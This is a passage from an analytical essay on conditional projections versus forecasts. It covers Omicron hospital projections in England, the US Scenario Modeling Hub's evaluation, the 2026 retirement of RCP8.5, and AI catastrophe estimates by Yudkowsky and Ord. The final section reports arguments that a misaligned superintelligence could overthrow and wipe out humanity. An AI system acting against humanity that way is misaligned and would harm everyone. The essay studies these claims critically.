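| Infections | 600,000–2 million | 212,000 reported cases |
| Hospital admissions | 3,000–10,000 | 2,000–2,500 |
| Deaths | 600–6,000 | About 285 |

The first row makes the miss look larger than it was, because many infected people never took a test. *Dynamics of competing SARS-CoV-2 variants during the Omicron epidemic in England* used random testing to estimate that 6.9 percent of the population was infected at the peak in January, or about 3.9 million people. If they tested positive for ten days on average, roughly 400,000 people were catching the virus each day. But even the lowest projection for deaths was more than twice the actual number.

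### Why the Omicron projections were too high

Keeling and Dyson (2024) identified four causes in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*: Omicron was less severe than Delta, it passed from person to person more quickly, the booster campaign sped up in December, and people changed their behaviour. Both belong to the Warwick group, so they were partly reviewing their own work.

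Omicron's lower severity, which critics focused on at the time, can't explain most of the miss. The critics were right that Omicron was milder, and Keeling and Dyson eventually estimated that it was 49 percent as likely as Delta to put an infected person in hospital. But the Warwick group had also modelled milder versions. At 50 percent severity and under Plan B, they projected a peak of 13,600 admissions a day, about six times the actual peak. SPI-M-O reported that even at 20 percent severity, admissions would peak at between 3,000 and 9,000 a day without further measures.

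Medley told the MPs that the time between one infection and the next was "one of the critical issues". If it is short, cases can double quickly even if each person infects relatively few others. Keeling and Dyson's simplest model shows how this affects the peak, using the growth rate *r*, the infectious period *ρ* and the share of people who are susceptible. Each infected person initially infects 1 + *rρ* others.

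| Growth rate per day | Infectious period | People each person infects at first | Peak share of population infected per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7 days | 3.8 | 4.4% |
| 0.4 | 4.7 days | 2.9 | 4.1% |
| 0.2 | 7 days | 2.4 | 1.9% |

These figures assume that half the population is susceptible. Shortening the infectious period by a third barely lowers the peak, whereas halving the growth rate more than halves the peak. Keeling and Dyson found that something close to this halving of the growth rate had happened in England. Omicron's growth rate was about 0.4 per day higher than Delta's until 13 December, but only about 0.2 higher after that date, in all seven regions of the health service. If people halve their contacts, both variants spread half as fast, so the difference between their growth rates shrinks.

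Keeling and Dyson call the change in behaviour "arguably most important" of the four causes. In their fuller model, people's precautions and the school holidays together cut transmission to about 35 percent of its level under pre-pandemic contact. Before the wave, the Warwick group had assumed about 68 percent under Plan B and 38 percent under a fairly strict temporary lockdown. Behaviour in England therefore changed roughly as much as the group had assumed it would under a lockdown, although the government did not order one.

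This estimate is partly circular, since Keeling and Dyson inferred the behaviour from the epidemic it is meant to explain. But other evidence also supports a change in behaviour. The slowdown on 13 December appears in the proportion of tests that were positive for Omicron, which doesn't depend on hospital admissions, and surveys found that people were testing themselves more, wearing masks more often and meeting fewer people over Christmas. The data don't show why, but Plan B had just begun, and on 12 December Boris Johnson had warned of a "tidal wave" of Omicron.

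LSHTM's projections initially became less accurate when the team used better data. In the team's first paper, the most optimistic scenario had a peak of 1,500 to 3,700 admissions a day without further restrictions, a range that includes the actual peak. The team then learned that Omicron was spreading faster than they had assumed, and raised the range to 4,000 to 7,000. The first version's growth rate was too low for early December, but this had probably offset its failure to include a change in people's behaviour.

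The government imposed nothing beyond Plan B, as both groups had assumed. But they had also assumed that people would not take extra precautions in response to the risk, and people did. SPI-M-O disclosed this second assumption in a table at the end of its 19 December statement, with a warning that behaviour could change the peak "in either direction". The statement's summary lists severity and boosters as key uncertainties, but not behaviour. A minister who read only the summary would have thought that the projection depended mainly on the virus, the vaccines and the government's decision.

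### Medley's exchange with Fraser Nelson

On 18 December, two days before the cabinet met, Medley answered questions on Twitter from Fraser Nelson, the editor of The Spectator, a conservative magazine. The bank JP Morgan had recalculated LSHTM's results assuming a milder virus and shorter hospital stays. It projected that Covid patients would fill about a third as many beds at the end of January as at the peak a year earlier, which would be "manageable without further restrictions". Nelson asked why the government's modellers had not presented a scenario like this.

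Medley replied that the scenarios were not predictions. Nelson's *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee* quotes him as adding, "We generally model what we are asked to model", and explaining that decision-makers were generally interested only in "situations where decisions have to be made". Nelson concluded that the modellers had a very limited brief and were producing worst cases without considering how plausible these were. City A.M.'s *Modellers exclude South Africa data indicating Omicron is milder than Delta variant* presented the exchange as a revelation that the modellers had left out the good news.

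That claim was too strong, because the Warwick results discussed at SAGE on 16 December already included a severity of 20 percent, and SPI-M-O's statement of 19 December went down to 10 percent. The South African evidence was also less reliable than Nelson implied. One analysis put the risk of hospital admission at 20 percent of Delta's, less than half of Keeling and Dyson's later estimate for England. JP Morgan was right that hospitals would manage without further restrictions, but mildness was only part of the reason. Freedman called the reaction "an unfortunate misunderstanding, deliberate or not" in *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding*, though he thought Medley had created plenty of potential for confusion.

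Nelson had a better argument about the selection of scenarios. A minister deciding whether to impose a lockdown needs to know how likely the country is to manage without one. If modellers concentrate on futures in which the government has to act, they leave out the evidence for doing nothing. Medley told the MPs in March that nobody dictated the scenarios and that "we can model whatever we like", which is hard to reconcile with his tweet. He also said the worst outcome for him would be the government asking, "Why didn't you tell us it could be that bad?" This is a good reason to include a very bad case, but the low end of the range should then be better than the likely outcome. Medley acknowledged that the low end of the December range was not better than the likely outcome.

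Nelson also asked how likely each scenario was. Medley said the committee had deliberately given no probabilities, because nobody could predict what the government would decide or how the public would react. He compared the scenarios to savings plan illustrations, which show the return at several interest rates without recommending one. Uncertainty about the government's decision is a poor reason to omit probabilities, because each scenario already specifies the policy. SPI-M-O could have estimated the chance of more than 3,000 admissions a day under Plan B without guessing whether ministers would stick to it. Medley thought experts might have put probabilities on severity, but said there had been no time.

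Public reaction was harder to predict, and he had reasons to be cautious. In July 2021 transmission fell sharply over a few days, more than in any lockdown, while a phone app was telling large numbers of people to isolate. Nobody had foreseen the fall, and data on people's movements hardly reflected it. Bell reports that the Danish modeller Camilla Holten-Møller said her country's Omicron projections had been closer because they allowed for voluntary changes in behaviour. Medley said of leaving out such changes, "Maybe that is an error."

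A forecast might not have done much better. Keeling and Dyson generated artificial epidemics from a model they knew completely and tried to predict each peak from the early data. They could estimate the growth rate but little else until the peak was near. Australian modellers did publish forecasts, but *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* reports that these consistently put the Omicron peak about two weeks too late.

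### How the US Scenario Modeling Hub scored its projections

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which brought modelling teams together from December 2020, has a more systematic way to judge scenarios. Between February 2021 and November 2022 it published 14 rounds of projections, each covering three months to a year. Howerton and colleagues, who include the hub's organisers and many of its modellers, later evaluated these projections.

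In nearly every round, the organisers chose two important uncertainties and set a low and a high value for each, which gave four scenarios. For example, 70 or 80 percent of people might get vaccinated, and a new variant might spread slightly or much more easily than the old one. Between four and nine teams ran all four scenarios in their own models. For each scenario, each team gave a range of possible results with probabilities that assumed the scenario came true.

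The organisers then combined the teams' results by averaging their probabilities. For example, to find the chance of fewer than 5,000 hospital admissions in a given week, they took each team's estimate, dropped the highest and lowest, and averaged the rest. If the teams disagreed widely, the combined range was wide too. Averaging the teams' best guesses instead would have hidden much of that disagreement.

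Howerton and colleagues began their evaluation of the projections by checking whether the true value for each uncertainty had fallen between the low and high assumptions, which they call bracketing. The scenarios had bracketed 14 of the 19 uncertainties for which they had suitable data. SPI-M-O's range for admissions under Plan B did not contain the true value either, although it was a range of results rather than assumptions.

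Next, they selected the weeks in which a scenario's assumptions resembled reality. Suppose 78 percent of people got vaccinated and the variant spread much more easily. The scenario with 80 percent vaccinated and the more contagious variant is the closest of the four, so the other three don't count. If a variant that no scenario included becomes dominant in week 16, the later weeks don't count either. About 31 percent of the combinations of scenario and week remained.

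They scored only those weeks. One of their measures was interval coverage, the share of observations that fall inside the projected range:

coverage = observations inside their interval ÷ all observations

A 95 percent interval should contain the observed number 95 percent of the time. If it does so far less often, the modellers were overconfident. The combined projections' intervals contained the observed number 79 percent of the time for cases, 80 percent for hospital admissions and 78 percent for deaths. The typical individual model's intervals did so only 40 to 42 percent of the time, so combining the models removed much of the overconfidence but not all of it.

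A modeller could easily get perfect coverage by projecting between zero and a billion cases every week. Howerton and colleagues therefore also used a score that penalises wide intervals:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the observation falls outside

For a 95 percent interval, α is 0.05, so missing by 100 cases is penalized as much as widening the interval by 4,000 cases. The full measure averages this score over several intervals and adds the error of the central estimate. On this measure, the combined projections were between 39 and 58 percent better than assuming that current numbers would continue. They were worse than four-week-ahead forecasts, as expected, because those forecasts usually used much more recent data.

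The assumptions held for an average of 22 weeks (median 16) before an unexpected variant invalidated them. Omicron made one round obsolete before the organisers could publish it.

The method did identify bad models. In the two rounds before the Delta wave, the scenarios assumed values above and below Delta's actual transmissibility, but the projections missed the timing and size of the wave. In one 2022 round, the assumptions about fading immunity agreed with later research, but the projections were poor from the start and soon got worse. The scenarios' assumptions therefore couldn't fully explain these misses.

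By contrast, the hub's Omicron projections performed well for three months. The organisers had used early South African data to design the scenarios, which gives Nelson's complaint some support. But behaviour in the United States changed relatively little during that wave, so the hub's modellers had an easier task than the English modellers.

Howerton and colleagues also checked their selection of scenarios. If the models were good and the researchers had picked the right scenarios, the selected weeks should have had the best scores. They did in only 57 percent of comparisons. In the rest, the projections sometimes scored better under the wrong assumptions, presumably because errors cancelled out. The method also gives modellers an advantage over forecasters, because the researchers choose the best-matching scenario after the event, whereas a forecaster has to commit to one forecast in advance.

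The largest gap concerns public health restrictions. The first rounds included assumptions about how strict restrictions would be and how well people would comply, but Howerton and colleagues couldn't find data detailed enough to check these assumptions, so they treated them all as plausible. The hub's evaluation is therefore much better evidence about projections that depend on vaccines and variants than about those that depend on how people respond.

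### Can anyone show that an unmet projection is wrong?

A critic can reasonably object that a no-intervention projection can never be shown wrong if no country ever meets its condition. Whatever happens, the modeller can answer that people responded. A government learns nothing from a claim that no outcome could contradict, however precise its number looks.

The critic is right that no death toll from a country that responded can directly contradict Report 9's 510,000. But that figure is the output of a model, which also needs inputs:

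projected outcome = model(inputs, condition)

Researchers can check a no-intervention projection by measuring the model's inputs and by testing the same model under conditions that did hold. If later studies had found that COVID-19 kills 0.1 percent of the people it infects rather than about 1 percent, Report 9's no-response figure would have been roughly nine times too high, whatever Britain did. The growth rate before people respond is another check, though a weak one. The early Omicron projections matched hospital admissions until the beginning of January and were far too high after that.

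Re-running a model tests the model and its inputs together. Researchers have done this for Report 9 and, in simplified form, for old climate models. Howerton and colleagues suggest re-running the hub's models with updated assumptions, which would avoid having to choose the closest of four scenarios.

A companion scenario that assumes some response is a fair test of the model if the assumed response is close to what happened. If its projection fails, we should have less confidence in the no-intervention figure, but how much less depends on the cause. An error in the infectious period will probably make the model wrong in every scenario. Leaving out voluntary precautions will make the projection for Plan B too pessimistic, but it is not a mistake in a scenario that explicitly assumes nobody takes any.

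That condition may still have been a poor choice at the time. By December 2021, people in Britain had changed their behaviour in every earlier wave, sometimes without being ordered to. A government that wanted to know the likely number of patients needed at least one scenario in which people changed their behaviour again.

These tests work only if modellers state the condition beforehand and someone can measure whether it held. SPI-M-O did state its assumption about behaviour in advance, even if few people read it. Ferguson did not say that his forecast of 20,000 deaths had depended on protecting care homes until after it had failed. A condition such as "current restrictions continue" may also be too vague to check if nobody records how well people follow the restrictions.

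A projection of what would have happened without any response still can't be tested. Keeling and Dyson calculate that, with their final estimates of Omicron's characteristics but no increase in precautions, admissions in England would have peaked at around 27,000 a day. Even with data from the full wave, their 95 percent interval runs from 20,000 to 44,000. That interval also can't include everything that might have been different, because nobody has seen how people or hospitals in England would behave with 27,000 new patients a day. When a government stops an epidemic early, its potential size is even harder to estimate, because very different versions of a model can fit the data equally well until the epidemic nears its peak.

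## 2026: the retirement of RCP8.5 and the dispute over why it became implausible

RCP8.5's projected warming is for the last two decades of this century, so nobody can check it against measured temperatures for more than fifty years. In April 2026, the researchers who design scenarios for the world's climate models left emissions that high out of their new set because they no longer considered them plausible. President Trump announced that a UN committee had admitted its projections were wrong. Climate researchers and their critics disagreed about whether climate policy had made RCP8.5 implausible or whether it had been implausible from the start.

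### Seven scenarios, none without climate policy

Every six or seven years, modelling centres around the world run the same set of scenarios so that researchers can compare the results. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) coordinates the runs, and its ScenarioMIP group designs the scenarios. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) presented seven scenarios for the latest round in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions.

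They used "plausible" to mean that a scenario has a non-negligible chance of happening. They called this a subjective judgement and gave no probabilities, although they expected people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than the rest. They also dropped the most optimistic scenarios. Warming passes 1.5°C at least temporarily in all seven that remain.

None of the seven scenarios is a baseline. Gavin Schmidt argues that business is no longer "usual" now that governments have adopted climate policies, so it is more useful to ask what happens if they keep those policies, meet their stated ambitions or backslide. That makes sense for planning, but it leaves researchers without an up-to-date baseline for measuring what climate policy has already achieved.

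In the High scenario, governments repeal climate policies and stop cooperating, people adopt energy-intensive technologies, and the cost of renewable energy falls more slowly, perhaps because materials for solar panels and batteries run short. Van Vuuren and colleagues wanted its emissions to be "as high as plausible", and state that High is neither "business-as-usual" nor a no-policy reference for the other scenarios. The Medium scenario keeps the policies in force in 2025 and leaves out pledges not yet backed by policy. Van Vuuren and colleagues also warn against treating Medium as the "most likely" scenario.

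ScenarioMIP released the emissions data on 1 September. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) used a simple climate model to estimate the warming because the full climate models had not yet produced results.

| | CO₂ emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes) | Total CO₂ emissions, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | 126 | 7,600 | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2) |
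| High | 55 | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | 34 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |

### How "implausible" became "wrong"

On 16 May Trump wrote on his social network that the UN's top climate committee had "just admitted that its own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He presumably meant the IPCC. McSweeney and colleagues pointed out in their fact-check that the IPCC doesn't develop or own the scenarios and had published nothing calling any of them wrong. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the IPCC's working group on climate science, told them the "IPCC does not produce scenarios". Van Vuuren said his team had treated the IPCC's comments on the design like any other reviewer's.

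Journalists had made the same mistake before Trump did. The Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant put "UN Climate Panel Drops Doomsday Scenario" on its front page on 4 May, according to an excerpt from Pielke's survey of the coverage that C C posted on a discussion forum. In *Media Coverage (or not) of RCP8.5 RIP*, Pielke also quotes a Swiss headline crediting the decision to the "World Climate Council", the usual German name for the IPCC. After Trump's post, the New York Post wrote that the IPCC "had quietly adjusted" its scenarios, and The Australian wrote that scientists had "quietly scrapped the apocalyptic forecasts". But ScenarioMIP had held public webinars in 2023 and twice invited public comments on drafts.

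The mistake was easy to make because the IPCC wrote its own scenarios until 2000, its reports made RCP8.5 famous, and CMIP belongs to the World Climate Research Programme, another UN body. Even the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Scientists now say this worst-case climate scenario is 'implausible'* (2026), which carefully explained the scientists' side, began by saying that the IPCC "seems poised to retire" the scenario.

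Trump's larger mistake was to call the projection "wrong". By 2026 people could observe only the first two decades of its emissions path. Emissions below that path don't test the climate models, and they only partly test the energy model behind the scenario, because governments had adopted some climate policies.

Trump's administration had made a better criticism a year earlier. An executive order of May 2025 described RCP8.5 as a worst case based on highly unlikely assumptions and said federal agencies had used it misleadingly. It cited scientists' warnings that "presenting RCP 8.5 as a likely outcome is misleading". Hausfather told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was "a reasonable criticism" that people had too often mistaken the scenario for business as usual. Trump's post later made the same mistake the order had criticized, by treating the scenario as a forecast.

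Schmidt called the fuss "bad faith", arguing that every round of modelling gets new scenarios that start from more recent data. The starting point has moved from 1984, in Hansen's scenarios, to 2023. He is right that such updates are routine, but this one was unusual. In Hausfather's simple climate model, the highest scenarios behind the IPCC's previous three assessments all lead to 4.6 to 4.9°C of warming in 2100. The new High scenario leads to over a degree less, the first such fall in four generations of scenarios.

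The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in *RCP8.5* that the retired scenarios had "underpinned tens of thousands of peer-reviewed studies". Whether a study still holds depends on how it used the scenario. Schmidt explains that the IPCC's latest assessment described a world 4°C warmer by averaging climate models at the point when each reached 4°C, and that enough models reached that level only under SSP5-8.5. Those results remain useful because they don't depend on when, or whether, the world reaches 4°C. A study that used RCP8.5 to estimate how much flood damage a city should expect by 2080, however, needs to be redone.

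Some people who corrected Trump also made a doubtful claim. The British climate campaign National Emergency Briefing published *The IPCC has indicated extreme climate scenarios are no longer plausible* as a stock reply to the story. It correctly explains that RCP8.5 was not a prediction, but adds that the news "suggests the world has moved away from one of the most extreme emissions trajectories". That assumes the world was on such a trajectory, which Pielke disputes.

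### Pielke's growing son

Pielke's son was five feet tall at 12 and six feet at 16. Pielke jokes that he extended the trend, found that the boy would be nine feet tall at 28, and took him to a doctor, who recommended good food, rest and regular check-ups. The boy stopped growing at six feet two. The doctor's advice hadn't prevented him from reaching nine feet, because people don't keep growing at that rate.

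Pielke disagrees with researchers who say that climate policy made RCP8.5 implausible. Chris Smith, one of van Vuuren's co-authors, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future". Vautard told a journalist that the change showed climate policies do reduce warming. Pielke finds this account too convenient because it presents a flawed scenario as a success for the people who used it.

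He argues that a scenario's plausibility depends on the theory and evidence available when its authors write it. This is a fair standard, but it excludes some of his own evidence. He points out that coal's share of the world's energy began to fall around 2013, while in RCP8.5 it rose steadily. But the scenario came out in 2011, about two years before the decline began.

Pielke's evidence from before 2011 is stronger. It consists of the assumptions that Ritchie and Dowlatabadi criticised in 2017: unlimited coal, liquid fuel made from coal in place of oil, and slow progress in solar power. Solar panels had been getting cheaper for about fifty years, and Pielke thinks the modellers should have expected this to continue. He therefore says that anyone who credits cheap renewables with ruling out RCP8.5 has "causation backwards".

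He is less convincing when he treats it as decisive that the scenario needs more coal than the proven reserves. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite an estimate that burning all proven fossil fuel reserves would release about 2,900 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, puts total fossil emissions up to 2100 at 7,380 billion tonnes in SSP5-8.5 and 3,438 billion in High. SSP5-8.5 would therefore require burning about 2.6 times the proven reserves, and High about 1.2 times. Van Vuuren and colleagues accept this for High because companies may find more fuel, and better technology or higher prices may make known deposits profitable. Exceeding proven reserves therefore doesn't by itself make a scenario implausible, although a scenario becomes harder to believe the further it exceeds them.

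The two sides also mean different things by "plausible". Van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was always "low-probability, high-risk" and had "never been a likely outcome". In the survey Hausfather cited in 2019, energy experts gave it a 5 percent chance if there was no climate policy. Five percent is arguably non-negligible, which would make RCP8.5 plausible by ScenarioMIP's definition. It could still fail Pielke's test if those experts had not looked closely at its coal and solar assumptions.

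### Where the 0.7°C comes from

Two days after Trump's post, Hausfather published a reply, *On the death of RCP8.5*, with Glen Peters, his co-author on the 2020 comment in Nature, and the climate scientist Piers Forster. They concede much of Pielke's case. They write that a tripling of emissions by 2100 "may never have been particularly plausible", even in 2011, but that a doubling was possible. They think it would be wrong to credit policy and technology with the whole difference of about 1.7°C between RCP8.5 and the new Medium scenario.

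To estimate how much of the difference was real progress, they took the average of the no-policy scenarios in the database for the IPCC's latest assessment as the path the world had been on. That average is about 3.5°C in 2100. Subtracting 2.8°C, their estimate for a provisional version of Medium, leaves 0.7°C of progress. The remaining 1.0°C is the gap between RCP8.5 and an average no-policy scenario, which doesn't reflect progress. In 2019, Hausfather and Ritchie had called a projection of 3°C, instead of 4 or 5°C, "a testament to the progress in global decarbonization", but under the newer estimate, much less of the difference is due to progress.

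The answer depends almost entirely on the choice of counterfactual. The table subtracts the same 2.8°C from four possible choices.

| Where the world was heading | Warming in 2100 | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | 4.5°C | 1.7°C |
| The average no-policy scenario | 3.5°C | 0.7°C |
| The new High scenario | 3.3°C | 0.5°C |
| A no-policy world much like Medium | 2.8°C | 0 |

Pielke gives no figure, but the story about his son implies the last row, since the doctor in it had no effect. That row is not absurd, because some no-policy scenarios had emissions as low as RCP4.5, as Hausfather and colleagues mention, and the new Medium scenario has roughly the same emissions as RCP4.5's successor.

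Averaging the scenarios treats them as a sample of likely futures, which they are not. If many of the modellers made the same mistake, the average includes it too. Pielke says they did, and cites a chart from Ritchie and Dowlatabadi in which coal use grows across the whole range of earlier scenarios. In that case, both 3.5°C and 0.7°C are too high. But Hausfather and colleagues note that the database dates from 2022, so some of its scenarios already include cheaper clean energy, which makes the average too low.

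They support the 3.5°C with two estimates from before the Paris Agreement of 2015, 3.5°C from the International Energy Agency and 3.6°C from Climate Action Tracker, a group that rates governments' policies. By 2026 the tracker's estimate had fallen to 2.6°C. The tracker's estimates include the effect of existing policies and action, so the 3.6°C already reflected what governments were doing in 2015. The drop suggests that the outlook improved by about 1°C in eleven years, but it is weak evidence of how much the world would warm with no climate policy.

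Another problem is that the old scenarios and Medium differ in more than climate policy. ScenarioMIP's modellers also used newer assumptions about society. The middle population projection for 2100 is now 9.9 billion, a billion more than before, and average incomes in most of the storylines are 10 to 25 percent lower. The 0.7°C therefore combines the effect of policy and technology with corrections to the old assumptions. A new no-policy scenario, built with today's knowledge, would separate them:

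old average − Medium = (old average − new no-policy scenario) + (new no-policy scenario − Medium)

If the new scenario reached 3.2°C, for example, 0.3°C of the difference would come from correction and 0.4°C from policy. ScenarioMIP has dropped this kind of scenario. Its High scenario can't serve as a replacement, because the group deliberately set emissions as high as it considered plausible.

### Who made solar power cheap

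Anyone designing a new no-policy scenario would still have to decide whether to include today's cheap solar panels. Hausfather and colleagues argue that cheap solar is partly a result of policy. Bell Labs developed the technology in the 1950s, and the US Department of Energy funded further work in the 1970s. Germany and Japan subsidised solar panels in the 1990s and 2000s, and large Chinese investments later lowered the price further.

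The best answer to Pielke's analogy is that governments changed the price of solar panels, whereas a doctor can't change how tall a healthy boy will grow. The fifty-year trend he says modellers should have extended depended partly on public money. Without that money, the price might have fallen more slowly, as it does in RCP8.5.

The answer is a weaker defence of RCP8.5 than it seems. The scenario left out climate policy, but not research budgets or support for manufacturers, and many of those programmes had other aims. Most of them also began before 2011, so they can't have been a response to RCP8.5. A commenter on Schmidt's post praised the scenario for alerting people "in time to start the corrective policies", but some of those policies were older than the scenario.

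China's coal use raises the same difficulty. Liebreich, in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, writes that China set a target in 2006 to use 20 percent less energy per unit of GDP by 2010. He says this brought "an almost immediate end" to the steep growth in coal-fired power, and should have ruled out RCP8.5 before it was published. If he is right, the modellers should have known by 2011 that the growth of the early 2000s would not last, as Pielke says. But in that case a government policy ended the growth, which contradicts the idea that policy made no difference. Liebreich probably exaggerates how abruptly the growth ended, since by Pielke's account coal's share of world energy kept rising until about 2013.

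Van Vuuren's university, Utrecht, gives climate policy a modest role. Its *New global emission scenarios* lists three reasons for the lower top scenario: emissions have recently followed a middle path, renewable energy has grown faster than expected, and climate policy, "although still limited", is in place. The first describes the emissions trend without explaining it. The other two are hard to separate because government spending helped lower the cost of solar power.

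Pielke is therefore right that policy did not avert RCP8.5, and Hausfather and colleagues largely agree, but the evidence doesn't support his stronger suggestion that policy made no difference. The 0.7°C figure is a reasonable guess at the combined effect of policy and technology, though the true effect could easily be half that, or more than 0.7°C. Van Vuuren and colleagues recommend that researchers build scenarios that change past events as well as future ones. A scenario in which Germany, Japan and China never supported solar power would give a better estimate than an average of old scenarios.

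### The quarrel over "forecasts"

On 22 September Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells published an opinion article in The New York Times about the new scenarios. They wrote that "a new round of forecasts from the climate science community is pretty alarming". The next day, Pielke (2026) objected in *Fool Us Once* that there were no new forecasts, only projections that depend on scenarios. He added that the numbers came from Hausfather's article of 1 September, not from the climate science community as a whole.

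He was right on both points. In the September article, Hausfather had written that it "may be tempting" to treat Medium as a forecast, but that there was no reason to expect policies to stay the same. Three weeks later, an article with his name on it used the word "forecast".

The New York Times article did make some of its numbers conditional on today's policies. According to the passages Pielke quotes, it put the chance of reaching 3°C at about even by 2100 and three in four by 2150. In the notation of the flood example, these are values of P(3°C | Medium). They include uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions, but not about what governments will do. Pielke wrongly told his readers that the article gave a 75 percent likelihood "this century".

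His main complaint is about the year 2150. The energy models stop in 2100, and ScenarioMIP extended each scenario to 2500 with simple rules so that researchers could study slow changes such as melting ice sheets. Van Vuuren and colleagues judged whether the Earth has enough fossil fuel and enough room to store carbon dioxide for these extensions, but not whether any society would behave that way. They admit that some extensions strain even the physical limits. It is therefore misleading to say that conventional modelling of today's policies gives the odds for 2150. Medium's extension assumes that governments don't strengthen climate policy before 2100 and then start cutting emissions, which nobody has offered as a prediction.

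Pielke suspects that the later date is a way to bring back RCP8.5. He calculates that cumulative carbon dioxide emissions in High by 2150 almost exactly equal those in RCP8.5 by 2100, so the warming is similar. He quotes a companion post in which Hausfather gave High about a 70 percent chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150 and a 30 percent chance of exceeding 5°C. Hausfather had put these chances at about 60 and 20 percent in the article of 1 September, using twenty-year averages. Either pair of numbers is reasonable for a world that rolls back its climate policies and then follows the extension for another fifty years. A newspaper reader who sees only "4°C" and "2150" could mistake them for a forecast, as people did with RCP8.5.

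Medium is even easier to misread, because it starts from existing policies. Hausfather calls it "today's current-policy trajectory". Pielke wants to use the 2.3 to 3.0°C range between a scenario with later cuts and Medium as "the equivalent of a baseline or reference range". He also notes that Medium is warmer than other projections of current policies. For example, Climate Action Tracker projects 2.6°C, while Hausfather gives 2.9°C for Medium. Researchers can investigate that difference without waiting for 2100. Both figures are based on roughly the same policies, so most of the difference must come from the models or their other inputs.

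## 2020 to 2026: what estimates of AI catastrophe assume about the response

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for two decades, wrote that if anyone built a powerful enough AI, everyone on Earth would die. Ord's estimate allowed for what people would do to prevent a catastrophe, whereas Yudkowsky was describing what would happen if they carried on as before. They were therefore not giving an optimistic and a pessimistic answer to the same question, though it is easy to read them that way. Most other forecasters don't say whether their estimates allow for efforts to prevent a catastrophe.

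### Yudkowsky's condition

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in TIME that he hadn't signed because the letter asked for too little. He argued that if anybody built an AI much smarter than humans "under anything remotely like the current circumstances", everyone on Earth would most likely die.

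This is a no-intervention projection. It assumes that somebody builds such an AI under circumstances much like those of 2023. Yudkowsky thought that surviving would take precision, preparation and new scientific insights, and that the research could easily take thirty years. To gain that time, he wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with a limit on computing power that falls over the years, and governments willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

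Two days after the article appeared, he added a forecast on Twitter. He did not expect governments to adopt his proposal, and wrote, "I expect that we all die." In the notation of the flood example, he had already put P(X | no response) close to 1. He now put the chance of an adequate response close to zero, which makes the overall probability almost as high. He also wrote that if a coalition of countries did decide to act, "maybe we wouldn't die".

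Some journalists presented the article as a forecast. BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023) called it "a prediction of doom" immediately before quoting the condition. The Latin Times ran a headline saying that everyone on Earth would die, without an "if". Both accurately described what Yudkowsky believed, but not his argument in the article. A reader who thinks governments are more likely to act than he does could accept everything in the article and still expect to survive.

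Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) state the condition in their book's title, *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. In the central sentence, quoted by The Decoder, they write that everyone will die if any group builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, their reasoning is that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI's actions fit human interests.

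This condition is narrower than the one in TIME. A scientific breakthrough could change the techniques without any new law, while a treaty could stop people from using the techniques without changing them. The sentence also leaves open whether anyone will build a superintelligence. The book's description separately gives companies "a good chance" of doing so within years or decades.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also includes a story about how a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. In the book's online *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the story "isn't a prediction". They argue that any detailed path is unlikely because it depends on many uncertain steps, but that many different paths lead to the same end. Similarly, an onlooker can predict that a ten-year-old will lose to a strong chess program without predicting a single move. This is a good answer to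 critics who object to a detail of the story, but Yudkowsky and Soares need other arguments to show that the paths do all lead to the same end.

According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to align an AI with human interests, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last question is mainly about the response, because governments and companies may well change how they build stronger systems if weaker ones cause serious accidents first.

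### Ord's two bullets

Ord's 1 in 10 is an all-things-considered estimate, which allows for the substantial efforts that people would probably make as the dangers grew. He wrote in *The Precipice* that his estimates would have been "substantially higher", but also misleading, if he had assumed business as usual, with concern about the risks and the resources devoted to them staying where they were when he wrote.

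He gave a rough idea of how much the allowance matters. He wrote that humanity was perhaps heading towards Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, but he thought people would remove one before pulling the trigger. That would cut the risk from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6, his estimate for all existential risks together. If the response halves the risk from AI as well, his business-as-usual figure for AI would be about 1 in 5. He didn't publish such a figure, and the response could reduce some risks much more than others.

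People have overlooked that Ord's 1 in 10 estimate allows for a response to the risk. Someone asked on a forum, in *Why is Toby Ord’s likelihood of human extinction due to AI so low?*, whether Ord was simply much more optimistic than MIRI. He may well be, but comparing his estimate with the TIME article's conditional claim can't show it, because part of the difference comes from that response, which the article leaves out. Yudkowsky's addendum would be the right comparison. The questioner also described the estimate as a chance of human extinction, though Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes a collapse or a dystopia from which humanity never recovers.

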